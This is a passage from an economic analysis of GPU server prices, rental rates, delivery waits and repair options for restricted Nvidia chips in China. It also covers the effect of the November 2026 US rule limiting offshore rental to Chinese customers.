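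SMM's figures are also mostly asking prices. In July, one telecom operator was bidding only 65,000 to 68,000 yuan for H100 servers, and suppliers generally refused. SMM reported a completed deal in the same week for a server of gaming-class RTX 4090s at 7,000 yuan, near the bottom of the quoted range of 6,800 to 8,800. If H100 deals also closed near the bottom of their quoted range, customers paid about 75,000 yuan.

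Demand can also look larger than it is. SMM heard of two buyers each looking for 128 H100 servers and doubted that both orders were real, partly because a popular Chinese model needed far fewer.

### The reversal in 2026

In June 2026, a Financial Times survey found that GPU rents inside China matched or exceeded US ones, which Tom's Hardware describes as a reversal of the discount that smuggled supply had once made possible. For newer chips, other quotes support this:

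| Date in 2026 | Server | Yuan per month | Dollars per GPU-hour, tax not removed | Terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April | B300 | Up to 190,000 | 4.76 | One year |
| Early August | B200 | 100,000 | 2.56 | Existing lease, sold with the server |
| Early August | H200 | 120,000 | 3.07 | Three years, 128 servers |
| August 6 | H200 | 140,000 | 3.58 | Immediate delivery |
| Around September 1 | H200 | Up to 105,000 | 2.68 | Cross-border provider |

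The B300 figure comes from Pan and colleagues, and the other August figures come from SMM (2026) headlines. On the Ornn index, an H200 outside China cost roughly $3.15 per GPU-hour in late April. The August quote of 140,000 yuan works out to almost the same price, $3.17 before tax, although American rents had probably risen by then.

The H100 does not fit the survey's finding, because its published Chinese rents were still below the US contract price in July. The survey may have given more weight to newer GPUs or compared posted hourly prices. The large clouds cannot explain much of the increase, since Tencent announced a rise of only 5% in April and Alibaba announced rises of 5% to 34% for its computing cards. The gap between large and small providers must therefore have narrowed, and a survey with many small providers would show a bigger reversal than one with many large ones.

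Growing demand is an important part of why rents rose. 钛媒体's *算力租赁概念反复活跃，美利云3连板* (2026) cites an estimate by the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state research institute, that Chinese demand for AI computing grew by 417% in the year to the first quarter of 2026. Effective supply grew by 128%. Supply presumably includes Chinese chips, so we can't tell from this figure how many restricted GPUs arrived. But total supply more than doubled while rents rose, so the higher rents did not reflect a fall in available computing power.

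Chinese chips did little to hold Nvidia rents down. In July, an eight-chip Huawei 910B server rented for 13,500 to 22,000 yuan a month, according to SMM's *Huawei 910B2 Exit Dilemma* (2026), while an H100 server cost at least three times as much. Customers who could easily have switched would not have paid that much. *AI淘金潮下，算力租赁到底有多赚钱？* (高泽, 2026) cites people in the trade who said that universities and state companies bought Chinese chips mostly to comply with policy, and that moving software off Nvidia's chips could cause errors and delays.

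Since September 21, SMM has also published a composite rent that converts several GPUs, including Huawei's, into H100 equivalents. According to SMM (2026), it assumes a lease of at least one month, delivery within two weeks and payment in cash. On November 20 the rent was 16.535 yuan per GPU-hour, or about $2.47 with tax and $2.18 without, according to Yicai Global's *Shanghai Metals Market Launches Computing Power Rental Price Index* (2026). Completed H100 rentals outside China had averaged $2.74 in mid-October. The comparison is rough because the Chinese figure mixes chips, but it gives no sign of a large Chinese premium.

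### The B300 puzzle

In April 2026, the B300 server cost nearly twice as much in China as in the United States, yet its rent was unremarkable. The top Chinese quote of 190,000 yuan a month comes to $4.76 per GPU-hour. Without tax it is $4.49 at a 6% rate and $4.22 at 13%. Published benchmarks for similar chips around that time give very different gaps:

| Benchmark outside China | Dollars per GPU-hour | Chinese rent with tax | Chinese rent without 13% tax |
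|---|---|---|---|
| B300, SemiAnalysis' modelled retail rate | 3.00 | 59% higher | 41% higher |
| B200, SemiAnalysis composite | 3.68 | 29% higher | 15% higher |
| Blackwell chips, as given by 中财网 | 4.08 | 17% higher | 3% higher |
| B200, Ornn, late April | 4.95 | 4% lower | 15% lower |

Even the highest of these premiums is well short of the 86% by which the server price exceeded the American one. A simple payback period, the purchase price divided by the monthly rent, makes the difference easier to see:

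| Buyer | Price of server | Rent per month | Months to recover the price |
|---|---|---|---|
| In China, late 2025 | 4 million yuan | 190,000 yuan | 21 |
| In China, April 2026 | 7 million yuan | 190,000 yuan | 37 |
| In the US, at the SemiAnalysis composite | $550,000 | $21,500 | 26 |
| In the US, at the Ornn rent | $550,000 | $28,900 | 19 |

The American rows use B200 rents for a B300 server, so the true payback periods were probably somewhat shorter. The April buyer in China would have needed a rent of about 273,000 yuan a month, or $6.86 per GPU-hour, to recover the price in 26 months.

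Running costs and tax lengthen all these payback periods. Suppose the Chinese owner spends $3,000 a month on electricity, space and repairs, and pays 13% VAT out of the rent with no purchase invoice to offset it. The April buyer would need 47 months to break even, and the earlier buyer 27.

Thirty-seven months falls within the range given by the people 高泽 interviewed, though their rules differ widely. Wang Yan, who runs the computing business of a company serving university researchers, plans on four years. A cross-border dealer who goes by "ian" says two and a half to three years is normal for mainstream servers. A manager at a third company gives 12 to 18 months for heavily used servers that sell a model's output instead of machine time. SMM used three years when it estimated the cost of another type of server from its rent.

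A three-year rule applied to the April price gives 7,000,000 ÷ 36 = 194,000 yuan a month, close to the top rent that Reuters reported. The landlords who asked 190,000 may have done this calculation. If so, the Chinese rent was in line with the cost of a new server, and part of the puzzle is why American rents were high enough to repay a server in about two years. For a $550,000 server, the same rule gives only $2.62 per GPU-hour.

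### Four explanations for the low rent

Some landlords had bought earlier and could afford to charge less. Wang told 高泽 that investors who bought high-end servers cheaply in 2024 and 2025 had expected to recover their money in three to five years, and that soaring prices had cut this to about two. That is close to the 21-month payback period for a B300 bought at 4 million yuan. But these owners do not have to charge less, because someone who paid 4 million could sell the server for 7 million and gives up that money by continuing to rent it out.

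Buying early matters more if servers are hard to sell. High-end servers usually rent on contracts of one to three years, so an owner may be unable to deliver one free of a lease. The B200 servers in SMM's August headline came with a lease at 100,000 yuan a month, when an older H200 rented for up to 140,000. If that lease was signed early, it would explain why the better chip earned less.

The April figures are consistent with competition from offshore rental. Similar chips rented abroad for about $4 to $5 per GPU-hour, well below $6.86. No comparable legal alternative held down server prices inside China. Some firms also turned to rental because buying had become too expensive, which should have pushed rents up, but the top quote stayed close to offshore rents.

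A direct test requires the rents that Chinese customers paid abroad, and few of these are public. The dealer ian, who has invested $11 million in a site in Kuala Lumpur, quoted Chinese customers up to 105,000 yuan for an H200 server, 13% to 25% less than the August quotes inside China. If his servers were in Malaysia, the difference is the premium customers paid for GPUs inside China, but 高泽 does not say where they were. Since September 1, SMM (2026) has published list prices for H100s and H200s in Singapore, Malaysia and Indonesia, so a regular comparison is now possible.

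Expected resale gains can also justify a low rent. Under the earlier rent formula, with 10% interest and $3,000 a month in running costs, a server bought for 7 million yuan and rented at 190,000 a month covers its costs if it loses no more than 19% of its purchase price each year, which means selling for about 3 million yuan after three years. Under the less favourable tax assumption, the limit is 15% a year and the resale price is 3.8 million. Expecting either resale price did not require much optimism in April. TrendForce reports that an H200 server bought for 2.45 million yuan in February 2025 was worth 3 million after more than a year of use.

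By early August a B300 server cost more than 12 million yuan, so the April buyer had gained 5 million on paper, equal to 26 months of rent. Banks have started to lend against GPUs, and ian told 高泽 that a long lease is the main document they want to see. Some owners use these loans to buy more servers, which raises prices further as long as everyone expects them to rise. Borrowing this way is risky because prices can fall quickly. 钛媒体's *一张显卡两周跌4000块，算力租赁的"房东"们被套住了*, from December 3, 2026, describes rental owners caught out when the price of a card fell by 4,000 yuan in two weeks.

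**Differences in contract terms** also explain part of the puzzle. The Chinese figure is the highest rent on a one-year contract for a B300, whereas the Ornn benchmark is an average spot rent for a B200. In SMM's H200 quotes from August, immediate delivery cost 17% more than a three-year agreement. Rents on old contracts can also fall far below current rates. In the United States, a cloud provider told Baseten, a company that runs AI models for customers, that its B200 rent would rise from $2.63 to $5.10 per GPU-hour on renewal in October, according to 钛媒体's *算力租赁概念拉升，东方国信20cm涨停* (2026).

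Comparing prices for the same chip would probably make the Chinese rent look even lower. If Liquid Compute's B300 index had grown at a steady rate between November 2025 and October 2026, it would have reached about $5.80 by the end of April, 22% above the Chinese quote. Actual growth was certainly less steady, so this is only a rough estimate.

Offshore competition and ordinary hopes of resale are enough to explain the gap between rents and server prices in April, and old leases also held rents down. By October the gap was harder to explain. A buyer at the quoted 17 million yuan would have needed 472,000 yuan a month, or $12.07 per GPU-hour, to recover the price in three years, while the American B300 rent was $7.72. Such a buyer was counting on a much higher resale price, earning more from the server than an ordinary rental business could, or not actually paying 17 million yuan.

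### What rents and server prices each capture

For a firm in Shanghai that needed computing power for a year, the April rent is the better measure of what the controls cost, because it reflects the option of renting abroad and every GPU already in the country, including those that arrived legally. By this measure, the controls added between nothing and about 40% to the firm's rent before tax. A firm that bought a new B300 server paid 86% more than an American buyer.

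Server prices show the effect of a smuggling crackdown more directly than rents do, because they reflect how hard it is to bring in one more machine. If the authorities closed every smuggling route tomorrow, the price of a new server would rise at once. The servers already in Chinese data centers would keep working, so rents might rise only as demand grew or leases expired. But server prices would also fall on a rumor that Washington was about to allow Blackwell sales, even though no extra GPUs had arrived. Rents are less exposed to such expectations, since the machine's resale value in 2029 doesn't matter to a customer renting it for one year.

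Wang says GPU rental earns his company a margin of only 5% to 10%, because hardware prices have risen faster than the rents its customers will pay. Customers' budgets therefore limit rents more than server prices, at least while server buyers expect to resell at a profit. A widening gap between the two suggests that server prices include speculation as well as the cost of evading the controls.

Rental prices are a weaker measure of access when dealers can choose their customers. The dealer ian prefers large gaming companies, which care little about the price and pay reliably, and he accepts lower rents in exchange for long leases. He turns away AI start-ups with a few dozen employees, so such a start-up may be unable to rent an H200 server from him even though the press reports a price of 105,000 yuan a month.

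## Waiting times, empty stocks and missing support

A price comparison misses the loss to customers who can't get a server at all, such as the start-ups that ian turns away. Some sellers keep prices where they are and make customers wait, or deliver something worse. The price gap would capture most of what the controls cost if sellers always raised prices until everyone still willing to pay could get a server without waiting.

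In 2024, China had both queues for AI services and low rents for GPUs. In June, Alibaba, Baidu and ByteDance told corporate customers with heavy workloads to wait in line for their AI services, according to *China’s AI companies are reportedly rationing the use of their services* (Lim, 2024). The start-up Moonshot warned users of its chatbot about shortages at peak hours. Three months later, the discount on A100 rents in China made computing power look plentiful. The queues are weak evidence about the controls, though, because a popular new service can outgrow its computing power in any country.

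### Are B300 servers out of stock?

According to 方, the Shenzhen resellers whose customers were settling for older GPUs in late 2026 also said that B300 servers had long been out of stock, both to buy and to rent, and that delivery took several weeks or more. In July 2025, by contrast, one distributor said "There's no shortage" and compared the trade to a seafood market, according to the Financial Times' *Nvidia AI chips worth $1B smuggled to China after Trump export controls*.

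Other reports from late 2026 suggest that stocks had not run out everywhere. Ferreira wrote in November that a buyer in Shenzhen only had to ask the right person. Stan reports that sellers offered thousands of B300s after the November rental rule, many of them originally meant for data centers with Chinese customers. *A Chinese reseller is pitching Nvidia B300 servers stored in Malaysia* (Amir, 2026) describes a company that claimed to have machines ready to ship to Russia. 财经杂志 reports that a middleman who toured three Hong Kong warehouses in early September counted at least four B300 servers, eight H100 servers and more than ten H200 servers.

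These accounts can all be true. One reseller may have nothing while another has a machine for $3.4 million, and a server in Malaysia doesn't help a customer who needs it in Shenzhen next week. "Out of stock" may also mean that the reseller can't get one at a price the customer would accept. A reseller with H200s to sell also has some reason to tell customers that they won't find a B300. The evidence suggests that the supply of B300s in Shenzhen is thin and uneven, but it is too anecdotal to establish a national shortage.

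Even a written notice can be unreliable. In March 2025, H3C, a Chinese server maker, appeared to warn clients that its stock of H20s was nearly gone (Reuters, *China's H3C warns of Nvidia AI chip shortage amid surging demand*). After the story came out, H3C denied issuing the notice.

### Delivery times in China and elsewhere

Only the delay beyond what unrestricted buyers face can be attributed to the controls, and those buyers also had to wait in 2026. In the spring, SemiAnalysis heard that new Blackwell installations would not be ready until June or July. Customers had already booked the capacity due to open before August or September, and some large neoclouds had stopped renting out single servers.

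By late November, new orders for B300s took 26 to 40 weeks, according to *B300 rental prices fall as Asia’s data centres look for US buyers* (Stan, 2026), which cites the Taiwanese newspaper China Times. *英伟达B300 GPU交期大幅拉长 消费显卡产能恐遭进一步挤压* (东方财富网, 2026) gives the same range. The two reports appeared on the same day and probably share a source.

| Date in 2026 | Type of purchase | Product | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
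| Spring | New rental capacity outside China | Blackwell GPUs | Until June or July |
| Early August | Gray market, delivery to Shenzhen | B300 server | 8–12 weeks |
| September | Gray market, signed contract | B300 server | 4–8 weeks |
| November | New order through normal channels | B300 | 26–40 weeks |
| November | New order through normal channels | GB300 (B300s combined with Nvidia's own central processors) | 14–26 weeks |
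| November | New order through normal channels | RTX Pro cards for servers and workstations | Over 26 weeks |

On these figures, a gray-market buyer got a B300 sooner than someone who ordered a new one legally. The figures are from different dates, but 东方财富网 also reports that most orders from the previous two quarters would arrive in the second or third quarter of 2027, so a legal order placed in August would typically have taken at least eight months.

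The likely explanation is that another company had already done the waiting. Gray-market servers often come from orders placed months earlier, and the Shenzhen buyer pays to skip the queue. The controls still add a detour. A purchasing agent told 财经杂志 that servers first have to be switched on in a third country and then travel through Hong Kong. If an American could get a server from a dealer's warehouse in two weeks, the detour would make the Shenzhen buyer wait two to ten weeks longer.

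Promised delivery times are also shorter than real ones if sellers break their contracts. When a seller backs out on the delivery date and the buyer has to start again,

expected wait = promised wait ÷ (1 − chance of default)

If the promised wait is eight weeks and the chance of default is one in three, the buyer's expected wait is twelve weeks. The one-in-three figure is only an illustration, because nobody has published a default rate. The September contract set a 5% penalty for late delivery, or 515,000 yuan per server, which is little protection when spot prices are rising by millions of yuan.

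Chinese companies can legally buy some RTX Pro cards, but the wait is long. Downing reported in November that these cards and offshore rental were both running short. A Chinese firm that orders permitted cards joins the same queue as other buyers, so the controls don't explain the whole wait. But they may have lengthened the queue for everyone by pushing Chinese demand towards the cards that remain legal.

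### Repairs without Nvidia

Nvidia told Reuters in April 2026 that it provides no service or support for diverted systems, and called unlawful diversion "a recipe for failure" (The Standard's *Prices of Nvidia's B300 server at US$1 million in China*). Elsewhere, Nvidia usually replaces a defective GPU under a warranty that normally lasts three years, but the buyer of a smuggled server has to find a repair shop.

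About a dozen small companies in China offered repairs for banned Nvidia AI chips by July 2025, according to BNN Bloomberg's *In China, repair demand for banned Nvidia AI chipsets booms* (2025), a Reuters report. One company repaired up to 500 AI chips a month and had a test room with space for 256 servers. It charged 10,000 to 20,000 yuan per GPU, or 3% to 6% of an H100's share of a server's price in September 2024. A second company, which could repair up to 200 chips a month, charged about 10% of the GPU's original price.

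The repair firms' order books suggest that using restricted GPUs without Nvidia's support is workable, at least for older chips. Nvidia called it "a nonstarter, both technically and economically", but the company has an interest in persuading Washington that smuggled GPUs are of little use. The shops mostly worked on H100s and A100s, and newer chips may be harder to repair. Gamers Nexus found independent shops salvaging parts from dead circuit boards, and there are presumably far fewer dead B300s to take parts from.

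Some of the repair cost would exist even without the controls. Industry sources told Reuters that a GPU generally runs for two to five years before it needs repair. A GPU that fails in its fourth year would be out of warranty in the United States as well.

### Older chips and rented clusters

A buyer who can't get a B300 may take an older or weaker GPU, which can distort average prices. In June 2026, an A100 server cost up to 600,000 yuan and a B300 server more than 8 million. If half of B300 buyers had switched to the A100, the average price this group paid per server would have fallen by almost half, but those who switched would have got much less computing power.

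The fallback may be a sensible choice for running a modest model, even at an inflated price. TechSpot attributes the RTX 6000 Pro's popularity among AI start-ups to its 96 gigabytes of memory, since a card's memory limits how large a model it can run. At 130,000 yuan, the card costs about 1,350 yuan per gigabyte. The B300 server cost about 3,470 yuan per gigabyte, with 288 gigabytes on each GPU. However, the start-up still has to buy a machine for its cards, and the B300 is much faster. Tom's Hardware reports that some companies were also modifying gaming GPUs for AI work, which suggests that they had fewer good options.

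Renting offshore gives access to the newest chips but has drawbacks. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI developers explore renting Nvidia’s Rubin GPU in the cloud*, drawing on the Wall Street Journal, discusses Chinese plans to rent Rubin, the generation after Blackwell. Renters can expect queues, slower cross-border connections, limited allocations and little freedom to customize the system. Insiders said that renting Blackwell chips had already been costly and awkward.

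American start-ups that rent GPUs also share machines and depend on someone else's schedule. The export controls add the distance between Chinese customers and the machines they rent, and any limits that apply only to Chinese customers. Distance matters more for answering users' questions, where every response has to cross the border, than for training, where most communication stays inside the data center.

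Cluster size may be a greater handicap for training. A developer limited to a small cluster can run fewer experiments and has to train smaller models or take longer over each one. Some US data centers run hundreds of thousands of Blackwell GPUs. The Chinese developer Moonshot leased only 256 B300 GPUs, in 32 servers, in August 2026, according to a Beijing filing that Bloomberg examined and 鉅亨網, a Taiwanese financial news site, summarized. Moonshot may well have had other machines. Money also limits cluster size. The bank UBS estimated that China's largest cloud companies invested about $57 billion in 2025, roughly a tenth as much as their American counterparts, so they would probably have built smaller clusters even with unrestricted access to Nvidia's chips.

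### Adding delay and quality to the price

To compare a late, unsupported server with an ordinary one, an analyst can put all the costs into money:

full cost = price paid + value of time lost + cost of lower reliability or an older chip

The value of the time lost is the project's value multiplied by the share of it lost each month and by the number of extra months.

Suppose a company in Shanghai bought ten B300 servers in April 2026 for a project worth $20 million. At 7 million yuan each, the servers cost $10.25 million, while an American competitor paid $5.5 million. Assume that:

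- The Shanghai company gets its servers two months later than the American one.
- Eight of its 80 GPUs fail each year for three years, the length of a normal warranty.
- Each repair costs $5,000 and stops a server for two weeks longer than a warranty replacement would. A lost week is worth about $6,400, based on the top Chinese rent of 190,000 yuan a month.

The 24 repairs then cost $120,000, and the lost server time about $308,000. The full cost depends mainly on how much a month matters:

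| | A month's delay costs 2% of the project | A month's delay costs 10% of the project |
|---|---|---|
| Servers | $10.25 million | $10.25 million |
| Two extra months | $0.80 million | $4.00 million |
| Repairs and lost server time | $0.43 million | $0.43 million |
| Full cost | $11.48 million | $14.68 million |
| Premium over the American price | 109% | 167% |

The price gap alone was 86%. The lower rate might suit a company improving an existing product, while the higher rate might suit a developer whose rival could release a better model first.

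Counting the whole wait would greatly exaggerate the effect of the controls. If the American company waited three months and the Shanghai company five, charging all five months at 10% would put the premium at 276%.

Lack of support adds little cost as long as someone can repair the GPUs. If no shop in China could fix a B300, the company might have to replace all 24. At an eighth of the server price each, that would cost $3.1 million, almost as much as the delay does at the higher rate.

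September quotes give a rough check on the value of time. A B300 server for immediate delivery cost at least 4.7 million yuan ($700,000) more than one due in four to eight weeks. If buyers were paying only for speed, a month would have been worth about $500,000 per server. In the example, a month is worth $40,000 at the lower rate and $200,000 at the higher one, so buyers probably paid most of the $700,000 to avoid a seller who might default.

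A company can also limit the cost of delay by renting older servers while it waits. Suppose two H200 servers do the work of one B300 server. Renting 20 H200 servers for two months, at August's top quote of 140,000 yuan a month each, would cost about $840,000. A company that stood to lose $4 million from the delay would pay that, and its premium would fall from 167% to about 109%. But landlords often want a lease of at least a year, which would cost about $5 million. That is more than the company would lose from the delay, so it would do better to wait without renting unless it had a use for the H200s afterwards.

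## What the November 2026 limits on offshore rental did to prices

Until November 2026, a Chinese company that could not wait for a smuggled server could often rent a server abroad. Then, within about three weeks, Nvidia, the US government and some chip sellers all restricted those rentals. Comparing rental prices before and after can show how much they depend on Chinese customers' access, and perhaps what it costs a provider to screen its customers.

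### Who may still rent

The Commerce Department filed the new rule for public inspection on November 16, and it took effect on November 19. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), a press release, gives its purpose as stopping companies from using data centers in third countries to get around the existing controls on chips. The rule contains two separate licence requirements:

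| | Remote-access requirement | Country requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Where it applies | Worldwide | Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil |
| When a seller needs a licence | When it knows that the chips are going to a data center that will supply a large amount of computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo, or to their subsidiaries | For any shipment of advanced AI chips |
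| Main exemption | Commercial recommender systems, such as those of online shops and social media | Companies headquartered in the US, if the seller meets reporting requirements |

The Bureau of Industry and Security reviews remote-access applications case by case. It chose the five countries because it sees an unusually high risk that chips sent there will end up elsewhere. A data center that takes on large Chinese customers after buying its chips also needs a licence. Under the exemption, ByteDance could presumably keep renting GPUs abroad to recommend videos to TikTok users, but not to train a large language model.

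Morrison Foerster puts the limit at a combined TPP of 12 million, for one data center or for several linked ones. An H200 has a TPP of about 15,800, so the limit is about 760 H200s, or 95 servers. A B200 does about 4,500 trillion 8-bit operations per second, which gives it a TPP of 36,000, so the limit is about 330 B200s. Tencent's contract for 15,000 B200s in Japan is 45 times the limit. An offshore lease the size of Moonshot's, with 256 B300s, would be close to the limit.

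A data center that already supplied more than the limit has 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a licence to continue. Without one, it may face export restrictions later. All the price data so far therefore come from this grace period, when Chinese customers could still use GPUs they had already rented. Anyone planning a new data center for Chinese customers, however, had to reconsider immediately.

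On November 9, a week before the government's rule, Downing reported that Nvidia had set cloud providers a 51% quota for non-Chinese customers. To meet the quota, a provider with 10,000 GPUs that rented 80% of them to Chinese companies would have to move 3,100 to other customers.

After the rule came out, some sellers told neoclouds that they would supply no GPUs if any of the computing power would go to Chinese companies, according to *Nvidia sellers reportedly bar neoclouds from renting to Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026). This is stricter than the law, which does not restrict small rentals or recommender systems, but a flat refusal may be easier than checking how much computing power each customer will rent out and to whom. The report relies on two people who spoke to CNBC, so it is unclear how many sellers do this.

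### Prices inside and outside China

If these limits bind, providers that lose Chinese customers will look for others, and rents outside China should fall. Chinese companies that lose offshore capacity will look for GPUs at home, so rents inside China should rise. Any Chinese customers who can still rent abroad should pay more too. A worldwide change in demand for AI would move rents in the same direction everywhere. If the limits don't bind, because customers hide who owns them or BIS grants most licences, rents should hardly change.

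There are four published rental figures for the B300. The Business Times reports Liquid Compute's index, and EconoTimes gives the "implied" rent from an index it does not name. SemiAnalysis published its November contract rents in early December, and 华尔街见闻's *英伟达顶尖GPU价格首次“环比下跌”，需求崩了吗？* (2026), a Chinese financial news report, summarizes them. The fourth figure, the reseller's estimate that 方 reported, is the only one for China.

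| Rent | Compiler or source | Period in 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| B300 outside China | Liquid Compute | End of October to November 24 | −7%, from $7.72 to $7.19 |
| B300 outside China | Index in EconoTimes | November 21 to 28 | −5.7%, to $10.85 |
| B300 and GB300 contracts | SemiAnalysis | October to November | −10% |
| B300 inside China | One reseller | Mid-November to early December | Nearly +10% |

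All four moved in the predicted direction. If the Chinese rent rose by 10% while Liquid Compute's fell by 7%, the ratio between them rose by about 18%. A little over 40% of that increase comes from lower rents outside China, and the rest from higher rents inside. These figures are rough because the periods don't match exactly.

Sellers' accounts support the explanation that Chinese customers' capacity was coming onto the market. Jain of Liquid Compute linked the fall in prices to Asian data centers seeking American customers, but he didn't name any of them. According to Stan, Jack Duhamel, president of the marketplace GPU Mart, attributed the thousands of B300s offered for sale since the announcement directly to the rule and said one seller had given it as the reason. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* also describes a sudden excess of supply.

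The evidence for higher rents inside China is much weaker and relies partly on a single reseller. Quotes for whole servers also rose over the month, but only by about 7%, which is small compared with the differences between sellers. Comparing SMM's composite rent before and after the rule would be a better check, but the composite includes Huawei chips, so it would probably understate a rise in B300 rents.

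Chinese developers' release schedules offer some indirect evidence. EconoTimes reported in late November that US limits on computing power could delay Z.AI's next model from that month into 2027 and lengthen Moonshot's gap between releases from six months to a year or more. If so, these companies were struggling to find enough GPUs at home to replace those they could no longer get abroad. But a model due in November would have needed most of its computing power earlier, so the new rule is unlikely to be the main reason for Z.AI's delay.

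### Other reasons for the fall outside China

The timing makes it hard to attribute the 7% fall to the rule. Liquid Compute's two figures are 24 days apart, and 16 of those days came before the announcement. If the rent fell at a steady rate, only about 2.3 percentage points of the fall came after the announcement.

The limits could still have caused some of the earlier fall. Nvidia's partners may have known about the quota before the press did, and the Korean press had reported the government's plan shortly before the rule appeared. A provider that expected to lose its Chinese customers had good reason to look for American ones early.

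However, the index had already been falling during October. The estimated effect of the limits therefore depends on what the rent would have done without them:

| Assumption about the B300 rent without the limits | Expected rent on November 24 | Estimated effect of the limits |
|---|---|---|
| Resumes its average growth over the previous year, about 5% a month | $8.02 | −10% |
| Stays at its end-October level | $7.72 | −7% |
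| Keeps falling as in October, if it fell 5% that month | $7.42 | −3% |
| Keeps falling as in October, if it fell 9% that month | $7.18 | None |

SemiAnalysis's contract rents seem to be stronger evidence that the rule lowered prices, because most of the contracts had their first monthly fall on record in November and so were not continuing an earlier decline. But spot rents may move before contract rents, as Tunguz estimated, so the November fall in contract rents could be a delayed response to October's fall in spot rents.

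SemiAnalysis attributes the fall in rental prices to three sources of new supply. Nvidia is working with cloud companies such as Firmus and GMI to bring more than 600 megawatts of capacity online, mostly for leases of one to three years. SpaceX is building 3 gigawatts and plans to offer capacity on short leases. The export rule freed about 300 megawatts that providers had leased to overseas customers and now need to lease again. That is enough to run about 158,000 B300s at 1.9 kilowatts each.

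Those 300 megawatts are a third of the new supply if SpaceX is excluded, and about 8% if all 3 of its gigawatts are counted. If every megawatt affected rents equally, the rule would account for between 0.8 and 3.3 percentage points of the 10% fall. The rule's share could be higher, since a data center that already has its GPUs should affect rents more than one still under construction.

Even a modest amount of capacity can move this market. According to 华尔街见闻, providers committed nearly all their new GPUs to five-year contracts for most of 2026, and few deals ran for less than three years. Rents in those few deals may have been unusually high. SemiAnalysis considers the November rent a more normal market price, reached once trading had picked up, and does not think demand has weakened. If that is right, some of the fall would have happened without the rule.

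Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, replied that the average combined two markets, and that rents were still rising sharply for large clusters with fast networks and falling mainly for clusters of fewer than 5,000 GPUs with slower ones. If he is right, the rule is a less convincing explanation, because it most affects contracts such as Tencent's and so should have made large clusters cheaper too. The capacity that Chinese customers gave up might, however, consist of many smaller sites. Musk also has interests on both sides of the market. SpaceX was urgently looking for more GPUs to run its Grok model, but it also rents GPUs out and, with 3 gigawatts to fill, benefits if customers believe that large clusters are scarce.

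Other changes pushed rents up, so the rule may have lowered them by more than the net fall. Nvidia reportedly stopped shipping servers to four Southeast Asian countries, which would delay new data centers there, whoever their customers are. Long waits for new B300 orders also made existing GPUs more valuable.

Liquid Compute also has an interest, because its planned exchange could handle the capacity that providers now want to resell, and a post by Jain about the falling prices attracted wide attention. These are reasons for some caution about the size of the fall it reports, but the direction is fairly certain because SemiAnalysis and the index in EconoTimes also show B300 rents falling.

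### Looking for an unaffected comparison

Economists often deal with such problems through a difference-in-differences comparison. They compare the change in prices that a policy affected with the change in similar prices that it did not affect. Worldwide changes in demand should move both, so the difference between them is an estimate of the policy's effect. With rents, it is convenient to use ratios:

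effect of the rule = (new B300 rent ÷ old B300 rent) ÷ (new comparison rent ÷ old comparison rent) − 1

The EconoTimes figures for the week to November 28 can illustrate the calculation:

| Comparison GPU | Rent on November 28 | Change over the week | B300 rent relative to this GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | $2.95 | +2.1% | −7.6% |
| B200 | $9.52 | +4.7% | −9.9% |
| H200 | $6.88 | +14.7% | −17.8% |

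None of these results is a reliable estimate of the rule's effect. The rule covers all four GPUs, so the table has no unaffected GPU to compare them with. The week also began two days after the rule took effect, and providers may already have cut their prices by then. The H200's 14.7% jump in a week probably has a separate cause.

The table helps rule out a general fall in demand for AI computing, which would not make the B300 cheaper while the other three became more expensive. A sudden increase in the supply of B300s fits better, but the extra GPUs could be ones meant for Chinese customers or could come from new data centers.

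B200 rents are also evidence against a general slump. Silicon Data found that spot rents rose 28% from May to November, according to 钛媒体's *11月英伟达B200现货租赁价格较半年前上涨28%*. Rents on one-year contracts rose 22% and those on two-year contracts 14%. Rents on longer contracts probably rose less because people in the market expect GPUs to become easier to get. That expectation would have been a reason for B300 contract rents to fall even without the rule.

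A chip below the control limits, such as the RTX Pro 5500, would be a better comparison, but Chinese companies that can no longer rent B300s may rent it instead, raising its price. Comparing the two would then overstate the fall in the B300's rental price.

Comparing regions has a similar weakness. Suppose the rule lowers B300 rents in Malaysia by 10%, and Malaysian providers then offer their spare GPUs to American customers, which lowers rents in Texas by 4%. Dividing 0.90 by 0.96 gives a relative fall of about 6%, so the comparison understates the fall in Malaysia and leaves out the fall in Texas. Stan reports that Asian providers were also looking for customers in Western Europe, so comparing with rents there has the same problem.

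Comparisons based on the rule's own limits are more promising. A data center needs a remote-access licence to rent 400 B200s to Chinese customers, but not to rent them 300. If Chinese customers pay noticeably more per GPU-hour just above the limit, the difference is a good estimate of what the requirement adds to their rent. Prices can also be compared between American companies' data centers in Malaysia, which can import chips without a country licence, and Malaysian competitors, which need one.

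Both comparisons require data on individual contracts, including the customer's nationality, which brokers may have but do not publish. The data should cover at least September 2026 to spring 2027 to show how fast rents were falling before the rule and what happens when the grace period ends.

### What it costs to accept a Chinese customer

The cost of screening should appear as a gap between what Chinese and other customers pay for the same offshore GPU. Several indices track the rents customers pay in general, and SMM and the press report some rents inside China, but the offshore rent charged to Chinese customers is almost never public.

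The rents Chinese companies pay are hard to find in public data because large customers negotiate their contracts privately, and neither they nor their providers want to attract US officials' attention. A Chinese company may also sign through a foreign subsidiary or a middleman. Even if a provider reported a Chinese company's rent, published indices generally average over all customers, so readers couldn't pick it out.

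Even a published contract may be little help in working out an hourly price. Tencent's $1.2 billion contract for 15,000 B200s works out to $80,000 per GPU, which is $3.04 per GPU-hour if the contract runs for three years and $1.83 if it runs for five. SMM's list prices for H100s and H200s in Singapore, Malaysia and Indonesia are probably the closest thing to a regular price series, but we can't tell from a list price whether the provider would still accept a Chinese customer.

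The November figures give a rough estimate of what providers thought a Chinese customer would cost them. If a Chinese company was willing to keep paying $7.72 per GPU-hour and its provider rented the GPUs to an American customer for $7.19 instead, the provider gave up $0.53 per GPU-hour, or about $70 million a year for 15,000 GPUs. It must have expected the licence, the checks and the risk of losing its supply of Nvidia chips to cost at least that much. If it switched because a seller would otherwise have refused to supply it, the cost of keeping the Chinese customer could be far higher.

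The checks themselves should cost much less:

| Hypothetical cost | Per GPU-hour |
|---|---|
| 20 compliance staff at $200,000 a year each, for 15,000 GPUs | $0.03 |
| One such employee, for 330 GPUs | $0.07 |
| One percentage point more interest on a $550,000 server | $0.08 |

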